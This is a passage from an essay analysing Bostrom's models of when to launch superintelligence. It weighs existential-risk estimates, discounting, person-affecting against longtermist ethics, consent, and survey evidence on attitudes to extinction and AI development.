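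*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) gathers estimates from Toby Ord that help quantify x. Asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, climate change and natural pandemics together carry a risk of about 0.003% a year. New technologies other than AI, mainly engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers, carry about 8% over the century, or nearly 0.1% a year. These estimates are one philosopher's judgements, and they include disasters that would ruin humanity's prospects without killing everyone.

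McAleese says that if the older dangers were the only ones, people could delay superintelligence for 1,000 years without much added risk. Dangerous new technologies make such a long delay unwise. One response is to build superintelligence first and use it to protect against these technologies, but this leaves less time to make it safe. McAleese prefers to slow the other dangerous technologies too, which would keep x low while safety research continued.

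The hazard may also change. Suppose it is 0.1% now but will jump to 1% in 15 years, when more people will be able to make deadly viruses. If the risk from AI starts at 20%, the best time to launch is just before the jump, when that risk has fallen to about 4%.

A disaster can matter greatly to people alive today and still add little to x. As Bostrom notes, a big nuclear war could be devastating for existing people even if humanity recovered in the long run.

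The hazard x matters only to the extent that superintelligence would reduce it. If a successful launch only halved a hazard of 0.1%, the best wait starting from a 20% risk would grow from 29 years to 36. If a successful launch did not reduce the hazard at all, launching could only lower humanity's chance of survival.

### What a delay costs the far future

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom considers how many people could live if humanity spread through the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own and has about 10 trillion stars. If each star supported 10 billion people, the total population would be 10^23, and every second of delay in settling those stars would prevent more than 10 trillion lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.

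Galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay loses only a tiny part of what humanity could achieve, while extinction loses all of it. If the future would last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1% of it. Reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point preserves as much in expectation as avoiding that delay. Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian who counts all possible people equally should put safety far ahead of speed.

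If only people alive today count, reducing the risk by one percentage point justifies a much shorter delay, of about six months. In the basic model, at a 20% risk, each year of delay lowers their chance of reaching the long life by about two percentage points, because some of them die during that year.

Ten million years is the longest delay that a one-point cut in risk could justify, but the best launch date is much sooner. If there were no background hazard, the future would last a billion years, and safety work cut a 20% risk by 10% a year, the best wait would be 160 years. By then the risk would be about one in 100 million, and another year of work would save less of the future than the delay would lose. A background hazard of 0.1% a year shortens the best wait to 29 years, so other dangers limit the delay far more than the loss from leaving stars unused does.

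### Doubts about such large numbers

The argument assumes that future lives would be worth living. If the future held as much misery as happiness, preserving it would have no value under this way of counting. The argument also assumes that nobody else would use those stars, although Bostrom notes that other civilisations may reach some of them first.

Humanity would also have to survive for an extremely long time after the launch. If it still faced a 0.01% chance of extinction each year, it could expect another 10,000 years instead of a billion, and cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of about 100 years instead of 10 million. But the best launch date would hardly change. Starting from a 20% risk, the best wait would be 30 years instead of 29, because a shorter future reduces the benefit of safety and the loss from delay by nearly the same proportion.

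Discounting affects the date much more. Bostrom says the conclusion can survive some discounting of future goods, though utilitarians commonly reject discounting people's welfare just because they live later. But even a small constant rate compounds over such long periods, so at 0.1% a year, a life 10,000 years from now counts about 0.005% as much as one today.

If the future after a successful launch would be vastly better or more populous than the present, the threshold with a discount rate of ρ is approximately

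p* = (x + ρ)/(x + ρ + r)

With x at 0.1%, 10% progress and a 20% risk today, an annual discount rate of 0.1% shortens the wait from 29 years to about 22. A rate of 1% shortens it to seven years, and at 3% people should launch immediately. A planner can therefore count every future generation and still favor launching immediately, because at a 3% rate the value lost by delaying an enormous benefit exceeds the value gained by making it safer.

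Another objection is that counting future generations gives almost no weight to people alive today. A commenter on Bostrom's forum post argued that once 10^23 potential people count, eight billion real ones become a rounding error. The commenter called this "a ghastly moral stance" and would reject it even if AI were more dangerous than they believed. The objection is strongest when the interests of present and future people conflict sharply. In the basic model, waiting 29 years instead of eight months cuts existing people's life expectancy by 38%, from 1,121 years to 692.

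Much of the apparent conflict between present and future people arises because the basic model exaggerates the number of deaths. At the real death rate of 0.8% a year, existing people should wait nearly 11 years for their own sake, and they would lose only about 7% of their life expectancy by waiting 29. That loss could rise to about 13% because their death rate will increase as they age.

### Does the fear of extinction weaken the will to prevent it?

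Discounting may partly reflect the danger of extinction. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) studies how a person's chance of dying and humanity's chance of dying out affect the value of future benefits.

If a person's yearly risk of death is m and humanity's yearly risk of extinction is x, a selfish person multiplies the value of a benefit by (1 − m)(1 − x) for each year of delay. It makes no difference to them whether they die alone or with everyone else. Someone who cares equally about their descendants multiplies by only 1 − x if the population is constant, because they can expect births to make up for individual deaths but not for extinction.

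Growiec and Prettner also consider a gene's chance of being passed on. A death removes a full copy of a person's genes, but each child inherits only about half of them, so a birth only partly makes up for a death.

The next table shows how much a benefit 50 years away would count if 2.5% of people died each year. In the row for genes, births are assumed to offset half of the discounting due to ordinary deaths.

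| What matters | Extinction hazard of 0.1% a year | Extinction hazard of 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Only one's own life | 27% | 17% |
| The survival of one's genes | 51% | 32% |
| All descendants equally | 95% | 61% |

Paradoxically, people who take extinction more seriously become more impatient. Preventing a catastrophe usually means giving something up now for benefits later, so impatience makes prevention less attractive, which makes extinction more likely.

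Growiec and Prettner allow one exception. If people believed that a measure would lower the danger, they could both support it and lower their estimate of the risk. One example they give is pausing the development of dangerous AI capabilities. This is a large exception, because people who pay for prevention usually expect it to work.

Even prevention that works can be worth less in a dangerous world. With a constant hazard of 1% a year, humanity can expect another 100 years, and lowering the hazard to 0.9% adds only 11. Lowering it from 0.2% to 0.1%, an equal reduction in percentage points, adds 500. People gain little from escaping one danger if another will probably kill them soon. A measure that permanently ended most of the danger would not lose value in this way, and a successful superintelligence is supposed to do that. In Binder's model, a higher x is therefore a reason to launch sooner.

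The paper is theoretical and does not test whether people who fear extinction save or invest less. Growiec and Prettner use the mechanism to explain why humanity spends so little on prevention, but they also say that politicians currently act as if the risk were close to zero. If so, fear of extinction can't be making those politicians impatient. The mechanism is better understood as a warning about what might happen if people began to take the danger seriously.

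### How much would existing people give up?

Many people care about both their own lives and humanity's future. A commenter on Bostrom's forum post supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. The commenter started from the best launch date for existing people and delayed it until they had lost that much. With a 20% risk and 10% progress, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years.

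The basic formula confirms this. After 11 years, 76% of people are still alive and the risk has fallen to 6.3%. Their life expectancy, measured from today, is

40 × (1 − 0.7596) + 0.7596 × (1 − 0.0628) × 1,400 = 1,006 years

The best date gives them 1,121 years, and 90% of that is 1,009, so the exact wait is just under 11 years.

Future generations would gain a lot from this sacrifice. If x is 0.1%, humanity's chance of survival is 81% with a launch after eight months, 93% after 11 years and a maximum of 96% after 29 years. Waiting 11 years therefore achieves about three-quarters of the possible improvement and reduces existing people's life expectancy by a tenth. If people who favour launching after eight months had to compromise with people who favour 29 years, a date near 11 years would give the second group most of what it wanted while taking fairly little from the first.

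The commenter found that people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy would delay the launch by at least four years in every case in Bostrom's main table, and by 10 to 20 years in many. If they were willing to give up half, they would wait at least 28 years in every case. Their remaining life expectancy would still be more than 550 years if the initial risk was 20% or less, and more than 140 years if it was 80%.

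But the test doesn't measure whether the extra delay helps anyone. The commenter acknowledges that a sacrifice achieves nothing without safety progress. A delay can also be too long when there is progress. With a 20% risk and 10% progress, giving up half of life expectancy means waiting about 38 years. After the 29th year, more people die during the wait and humanity's chance of survival falls slightly, so existing people can usefully give up at most 38% of their life expectancy.

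### Putting both aims in one formula

A more direct way to combine the two aims is to add a weight on humanity's survival to the life expectancy of people alive today:

U(t) = E(t) + W · S(t)

E(t) is the expected years of life per person if the launch comes after t years, and S(t) is humanity's chance of survival. W is the value a person places on humanity's survival, beyond its effect on their own life, measured in years of that life. If W is 1,400, the person would give up 14 years of life expectancy to raise humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point.

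The best launch date is when the combined total stops rising. The risk at launch then lies between 0.9%, the threshold for humanity's survival, and 18.6%, the threshold for existing people. The table is for 10% progress and a background hazard of 0.1%, with a 20% risk today in the last two columns.

| Weight on survival (W) | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Life expectancy given up | Humanity's chance of survival |
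|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 months | 9.4 years | none | 81% |
| 140 years | 1.4 years | 10.3 years | 0.1% | 83% |
| 1,400 years | 6.6 years | 16.3 years | 4% | 89% |
| 14,000 years | 21 years | 31 years | 26% | 96% |
| 140,000 years | 28 years | 37 years | 37% | 96% |
| Only survival counts | 29 years | 38 years | 38% | 96% |

Someone who values humanity's survival as much as their own successful long life should wait 6.6 years instead of eight months. With the real death rate, they should wait about 16 years instead of nearly 11. The 11-year wait in the commenter's test corresponds to a W of about 3,000 years, so by its end people give up about 30 years of life expectancy for each percentage point gained in the chance of survival.

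The table also weakens the objection that longtermism depends on absurdly large numbers. If all 10^23 potential people counted equally, W would be in the hundreds of trillions of years, but a W of 140,000 years gives nearly the same date. Someone who doubts that humanity will ever settle the stars can therefore favour almost the same wait as someone who is certain of it.

### How much do people actually care?

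Commenters on Bostrom's post disagreed about how much weight people give to the future. One argued that most people are not longtermists, pointing to falling birth rates and the continued burning of cheap fossil fuels. The commenter also cited a study by Schubert and colleagues, which found that the people it surveyed did not consider human extinction uniquely bad.

Another commenter replied that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and centuries ahead for nuclear waste. This commenter thought governments often neglect the distant future because it is hard to predict, but they can be sure that an extinct population will have no future. Almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if the people already alive stayed happy for the rest of their lives.

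Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on nuclear waste or the climate, and may even make future generations worse off by leaving them large debts.

This evidence counts against the very large weights in the table, at least as a description of how people behave, but it doesn't show that W is zero. People can have fewer children and still want humanity to continue, and people who pollute may expect later generations to be rich enough to cope. The infertility example suggests that many people put some value on survival itself, but not how many years of their own lives they would give up for it. Researchers could ask people directly, although few people have had reason to consider trading centuries of life for a percentage point increase in humanity's chance of survival.

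### The analysis Bostrom put off

By early December 2026, Bostrom did not appear to have published his impersonal analysis of the launch date. Häggström criticises him for publishing the person-affecting analysis first and postponing the other, since misaligned superintelligence might arrive before he publishes it.

The 2003 paper and Binder's model supply much of what such an analysis would need, but both leave out the possibility that a long delay becomes permanent. Bostrom says in reply to a comment that speed may matter partly because it reduces the risk that humanity never builds superintelligence. If each year of waiting carried a 1% chance of losing that opportunity forever, and the loss were as bad as extinction, the effective x would rise from 0.1% to 1.1%. The best wait, starting from a 20% risk, would then fall from 29 years to seven.

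That assumption is pessimistic, since people could still live good lives without superintelligence. The commenter Bostrom was answering also doubted that the opportunity would be lost permanently. They expected civilisation to rebuild after most catastrophes, and thought that a totalitarian government without superintelligence would eventually fall. If so, a ban or the collapse of civilisation might set humanity back by centuries without ruining its far future, and there would be little reason to shorten the 29-year wait.

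## Should the decision rest on the interests of existing people?

A launch in about 11 years might be best for people alive today, while one in 29 years might be best for humanity's survival. To choose between such dates, people have to decide whose interests count.

### Why living people might come first

Governments already work mostly for the living. In the comments on the forum version of his paper, Bostrom grants that governments follow no consistent moral theory, but he thinks "benefit currently existing citizens" describes their behaviour less badly than benefiting all possible future people equally would. Voters also care fairly little about people in other countries, so counting all eight billion people alive today equally would be more generous than ordinary politics. Bostrom's former colleagues at Oxford, particularly Toby Ord, tried to get British policymakers to think more about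 future generations, but Bostrom believes they made very limited progress.

Governments can behave badly, so what they do is weak evidence of what is right. A better argument is that delay harms people who are alive today. About five million people die each month. If a launch had an 80% chance of success, a month's delay would deprive about four million of them, on average, of a very long life. Someone who is never conceived loses nothing in the same sense, because there is nobody to suffer the loss. Narveson's view is based on this idea.

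Ordinary people seem undecided about whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports that 183 Americans gave an average answer of 4.45 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 7 (definitely), close to the midpoint.

Another argument for focusing on living people doesn't assume that unborn people matter less. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* argues that people can predict only short-term consequences with any reliability, so they should be very reluctant to impose large, concrete harms on the living for speculative benefits in the distant future.

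But most of what living people stand to gain is also far in the future. Someone who counts only the next 100 years would prefer an immediate launch to no launch only if the risk were below about 62%, compared with 97% when all 1,400 years count. If only the next 50 years count, the limit is 42%. And if a launch killed everyone within a few years, those deaths would be a short-term consequence too.

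### One voice in a moral parliament

Bostrom suggests that the standpoint might be part of a more complex view, or "a caucus in a 'moral parliament'". He says he would not argue that it is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered.

People who are unsure which moral theory is true can use a moral parliament. They imagine a parliament in which each theory has seats in proportion to how likely they think it is, and they do what the delegates would agree on. To predict how the person-affecting delegates would bargain, they need to know what that theory implies. Bostrom calls working this out a "divide and conquer strategy".

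Such a parliament might not choose the dates in Bostrom's tables even if the person-affecting delegates held half the seats. The delegates would look for a compromise, probably a later date that is not much worse for existing people and makes humanity much safer.

Some readers doubt that the paper treats the standpoint as only one among many. One joked that a faction of Bostrom's parliament had staged a coup, since cooperative delegates would have insisted on a few more sentences of warning. Oliver Habryka runs LessWrong, the forum where Bostrom posted the paper. He suspects that Bostrom wants the standpoint to play a major role, and offered to bet another participant on it.

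Bostrom asked whether his earlier papers on the impersonal view deserved the same criticism, since that view is even further from how governments decide. Habryka thought not. He remembered at least some of them arguing for their moral assumptions, whereas the new paper does not have even a paragraph on the limits of its assumptions.

That is a fair complaint about the presentation, but the implications are still worth exploring. As another participant pointed out, people often justify building AGI on these grounds. Anyone who argues with them needs to know what the grounds imply, and with the real death rate they often imply a wait of ten years or more.

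### What people want besides a long life

The AI alignment researcher Jan Kulveit objects to the analysis even if future generations are set aside, because life-year totals leave out other things that living people care about. They want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand.

Bostrom answers that concern for parents offsets concern for children. He also thinks AI could help people understand the world by explaining things better and perhaps by improving their minds. Most people already use devices they don't understand, and even experts lack a theory of quantum gravity. He says the wish that the world not end belongs in an analysis of how to minimise existential risk, which he admits he "lamely" set aside.

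This last answer is unconvincing, because the wish belongs to people who are alive now. A woman of 70 may have spent her life restoring a forest for later generations. If humanity dies out, her main project fails. That is bad for her on any view that counts the success of people's aims as part of how well their lives go. A person-affecting analysis can include this loss without giving the unborn any weight of their own. Another participant argued similarly that each living person who cares about humanity's survival would add a vote for it.

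In his models, Bostrom assumes that only existing people count and that only the length and quality of their lives count. Kulveit objects mainly to the second assumption, and someone could accept that objection and still hold a person-affecting view.

Häggström also criticises the models for leaving out preferences. He anticipates the reply that people are confused about what they want, and that their true preferences are close to Bostrom's model. Häggström calls this paternalism. He doesn't reject all paternalism, but he rejects a kind that offers people very long lives along with a 95% chance of killing everyone. Bostrom writes that people may misunderstand their interests or adjust their answers to seem respectable, but he uses this to explain why surveys might not match people's interests. He does not argue for overriding anyone's preferences.

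The effect of these preferences on the launch date depends on how strong they are. One participant argued that most people care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends, so including their preferences would change the date little.

Some people may not want the benefits. Another reader pointed out that many people, religious or not, regard the pursuit of immortality as hubris. They might dislike a world transformed by superintelligence almost as much as the end of humanity. They could refuse the medicine, but they would still have to live in that world. A model that assumes they would have 1,400 good years misrepresents their interests as they see them.

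### Would earlier generations have gambled?

Habryka compares the standpoint to that of a sociopath who doesn't mind killing other people to avoid dying. Another participant called this unfair, since many committed altruists hold person-affecting views. The comparison fails for people alive today, because each of their deaths counts equally in the models. It is more apt for children born between now and the launch, whom the calculation excludes.

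Habryka also thinks the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to stake everything on a very slim chance of immortality, and that this would probably have caused extinction long ago or at least held back growth.

Suppose people in 1700 had 30 years left on average, and somebody offered them a potion that would either give everyone 1,400 more years or kill everyone. Taking it would have raised their life expectancy if it had more than a 2.1% chance of working. If they had taken it with a 3% chance of success, there would be a 97% chance that nobody was alive today. Their calculation would have left out the billions of people born since. By that calculation, waiting for a safer potion would have made sense only if they expected one within their own lifetimes.

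The chance of success that the rule requires shrinks as the possible gain in lifespan grows. This weakens the reply that no potion in 1700 had anything like a 2% chance of working, so people following the rule would have left it alone. If a successful potion gave people a million more years, a 0.003% chance would have been enough. Giving extra years less value, as Bostrom's risk-averse model does, would raise that only to about 0.05%. The required chance could also be smaller if failure did not kill everyone. If each person in a generation had given up the equivalent of three years of life to search for an elixir, they would have needed only a 0.2% chance of finding one.

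Almost everyone alive today is presumably glad that earlier generations did not take such gambles. That is a good reason to think living people's life expectancy can't be the only thing that matters, but it doesn't settle how much weight life expectancy should have.

Habryka argues that the choice of moral framework settles the answer in advance. If humanity should gamble anything on making the present generation immortal, and only AI can do that, then humanity should gamble everything. But if the danger is high and falling quickly, even people who think success would be infinitely good should wait, because waiting improves the odds of success.

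### The missing "if"

Habryka complained that Bostrom's paper often states its results without the assumptions they depend on. In the conclusion, for instance, Bostrom writes that surgery is the appropriate analogy for superintelligence, without adding that this is so from a particular moral standpoint. Bostrom replied that the standpoint is in the title, which ends with "Considerations for Existing People". Habryka answered that existing people care about the future too, so readers can't tell from the title that the analysis leaves this concern out.

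The wording partly supports Habryka. In the forum version, Bostrom calls it "plausible" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. The version on his website has "clear" in the same sentence. He also writes that the analysis supports no particular policy by itself, then offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth" as a possible practical upshot.

However, a claim about life expectancy does not need to be qualified by a moral assumption. Someone who cares only about the distant future can accept that an early launch would lengthen the lives of people alive today. The qualification matters when the claim is used to say which analogy is appropriate or what people should do, because the claim is then a moral one.

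Kulveit predicted that people would use the calculation loosely, to support a vague sense that faster AI is good. Bostrom found this plausible, but said he had no particular talent for staying "on message" and suspected that trying much harder would remove whatever value his work has. Another participant objected that this lack of talent was a reason to get help, and that Bostrom knows plenty of people who would have given it. Kulveit's prediction was a good one, since Beff Jezos praised the paper as an endorsement of acceleration.

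Häggström calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions as just what follows from one perspective. Taken literally, the analysis could justify risking all future people so that people alive today can live longer. Häggström had a similar worry when Bostrom took future people into account. Bostrom claimed in 2013 that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives, which, taken literally, could justify sacrificing living people for a tiny gain in safety. In a 2016 book, Häggström wrote that he felt "extremely uneasy" about politicians reading the claim that way.

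Häggström now worries most about Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He thinks that Amodei is intelligent enough to see the flaws in Bostrom's reasoning but has strong motives not to, and that Amodei might launch superintelligence without asking anyone else.

### Consent

Häggström thinks people should give informed consent before anyone takes such a risk with their lives. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, which even he thinks may be too much. Instead, he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He finds it shocking that Bostrom does not mention consent.

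Bostrom told Kulveit that the processes that decide the matter will probably be neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so the main question may be how people can nudge them in a better direction. He may well be right, but that leaves open whether it would be wrong for a developer to launch without asking.

Supporters of faster development can point out that people who die during a delay have not consented to it either. One commenter compared a government that halts AI to a gunman who stops a surgeon from saving a patient. An opponent replied that failing to help is different from harming, since patients sue a factory whose chemicals gave them cancer but not a scientist who retired a year before finding a cure. The first commenter answered that a ban is more than a failure to help, because it uses force against people who are trying to help.

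A ban does use force, but the surgeon in this example endangers only the patient. If the operation might also blow up the hospital, it would be reasonable to stop the surgeon until the other patients agreed, even if the first patient might die in the meantime. Launching superintelligence therefore needs more consent than delaying it. Less consent is needed as the danger falls, and few people would demand a world vote over a risk of one in a billion.

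If a majority consented, the minority would still face a risk they had rejected. Children couldn't give informed consent, although they would lose the most years if the launch failed.

A vote could also lead to a different date from the one that gives people the most years of life in total. Suppose the risk is 50%, safety work cuts it by 10% a year, and everyone votes for the date that is best for their own life expectancy. The world's median age is a little over 30, and at American death rates someone of about that age should want to wait roughly 23 years. If only adults could vote, the median voter would be about 40 and would want to wait around 19 years. World death rates would shorten both waits somewhat. The wait that gives the most total years is about 16 years. It is shorter because the old would lose far more from a long wait than the young would gain, while a vote counts them equally.

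The people who decide may want superintelligence to arrive earlier than most voters do. Another reader noted that Western politics is "something of a gerontocracy", which gives its leaders an extra reason to hurry.

### The non-identity problem

Person-affecting views also face objections unrelated to AI. One, which Derek Parfit made famous in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, starts from the fact that large decisions change who will be born.

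Suppose developers can launch either of two systems, both of which give everyone alive today the long life. The first leaves a healthy world to their descendants. The second gives everyone alive today one extra week, but people born after 2100 will be chronically ill, with lives only just worth living. Different people will be born depending on which system is launched, so the sick people would never have existed under the first. The second launch is therefore worse for nobody and slightly better for people alive today. Most people still think it would be wrong to choose it. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

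Some philosophers accept that the second launch wrongs nobody. Others compare how well off later people would be in each case, even though they would be different people. This gives the intuitive answer, but it also lets the welfare of people who don't yet exist affect the choice, which the timing models don't allow.

Very long lives lessen the conflict. If half the people alive today were still living 970 years after the launch, they would spend most of their lives alongside the sick, and many would have sick children. Their own interests would then give them good reasons to care about the distant future, though only as far as it affected them.

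### A painless end to humanity

Another objection starts from a case in which a launch gives everyone alive today the long life but leaves them all infertile. At the death rate Bostrom assumes, the last of them would die after roughly 33,000 years, and humanity would end. The timing models assign this outcome the same value as one in which people go on having children. Habryka thinks hardly anyone would be indifferent between the two.

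A defender of the person-affecting view can reply that people imagine disappointed would-be parents and a lonely, shrinking population, and that a fuller version of the view would count those harms. But even under that version, nothing would be wrong if living people did not mind.

The public does not seem to share this indifference. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, surveyed 436 Americans in two studies and 143 people in China. In each group, between 66% and 70% thought it would be bad if humanity died out within a century, and fewer than 10% thought it would be good. One of the American groups considered extinction worse if it was painful, but on average still thought it bad without suffering. The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect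 future generations, neither of which depends on anyone dying early.

### How bad do people think extinction is?

Someone can think extinction is bad without thinking it much worse than a disaster that kills most people. To separate the two, Schubert and colleagues adapted a thought experiment by Parfit. They asked people to compare three outcomes:

- no catastrophe
- a catastrophe that kills 80% of people
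- a catastrophe that kills everyone.

Most participants ranked them in that order. The researchers then asked these participants whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% and everyone dying. Those who chose the second difference judged extinction to be uniquely bad. Other participants answered modified versions of the question. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

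| Version of the question | British public | American public |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become infertile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Participants are reminded of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants have a very long, wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

The British sample had 1,251 people and the American one 855, divided among the five versions. In the United States, the difference between the infertility version and the basic one was not quite statistically significant. In a separate group of people committed to reducing existential risk, 86% found extinction uniquely bad even in the basic version.

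The basic result seems to support the person-affecting standpoint, since most people seem to focus on the victims. But a short reminder about the future doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, so Schubert and colleagues warn that the first answers may not be people's considered views. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad.

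A majority could also choose the first difference while caring a great deal about humanity's future. With eight billion people alive, the first difference is 6.4 billion deaths, and the second is 1.6 billion deaths plus the loss of that future. Someone who thought this loss was as bad as four billion further deaths would still call the first difference greater.

However, someone can choose the second difference while giving humanity's survival too little weight to change their preferred launch date much. People should choose it if they think losing humanity's future is worse than 4.8 billion deaths. At 40 years of life lost per death, that equals about 24 years for each person alive today. In the basic model, even a weight of 140 years on humanity's survival lengthens the wait by less than a year. People who answer the question differently might therefore want almost the same date, and two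 people who both find extinction uniquely bad might want dates decades apart if they weight survival very differently.

Survey answers also depend on which alternatives people are given. In one of the American samples in Coleman and colleagues, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. When participants in another sample ranked eight issues, reducing that risk came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. That ranking fits Bostrom's description of governments that mainly serve people alive today. But extinction would kill them too, so a low ranking may reflect doubt that it will happen soon rather than indifference to future generations.

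### What do people want from AI?

Most Americans want AI development to slow down. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same of promoting innovation. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and are optimistic about scientific advances from AI but worried about jobs.

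These answers don't show that people reject the person-affecting standpoint. Someone who cares only about living people could want slower development to protect jobs, or because a few more years of safety work would improve their own chances. Ortutay and Sanders quote a truck driver in Minnesota who fears that self-driving trucks will replace him. The pace question was also about AI in general. Respondents did not have to choose between a risk of extinction and the prospect of living for centuries, and their answers might change if a cure for ageing seemed close.

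No poll can show whether possible future people matter morally. If most people alive in 1700 had wanted to take the potion, that would not have made it right. But what people want directly affects whether they consent, and how well a launch would serve their interests if those include their hopes for humanity. A developer who rushed to launch now could not claim the American public's consent, and Americans are only about 4% of the people whose lives would be at stake.
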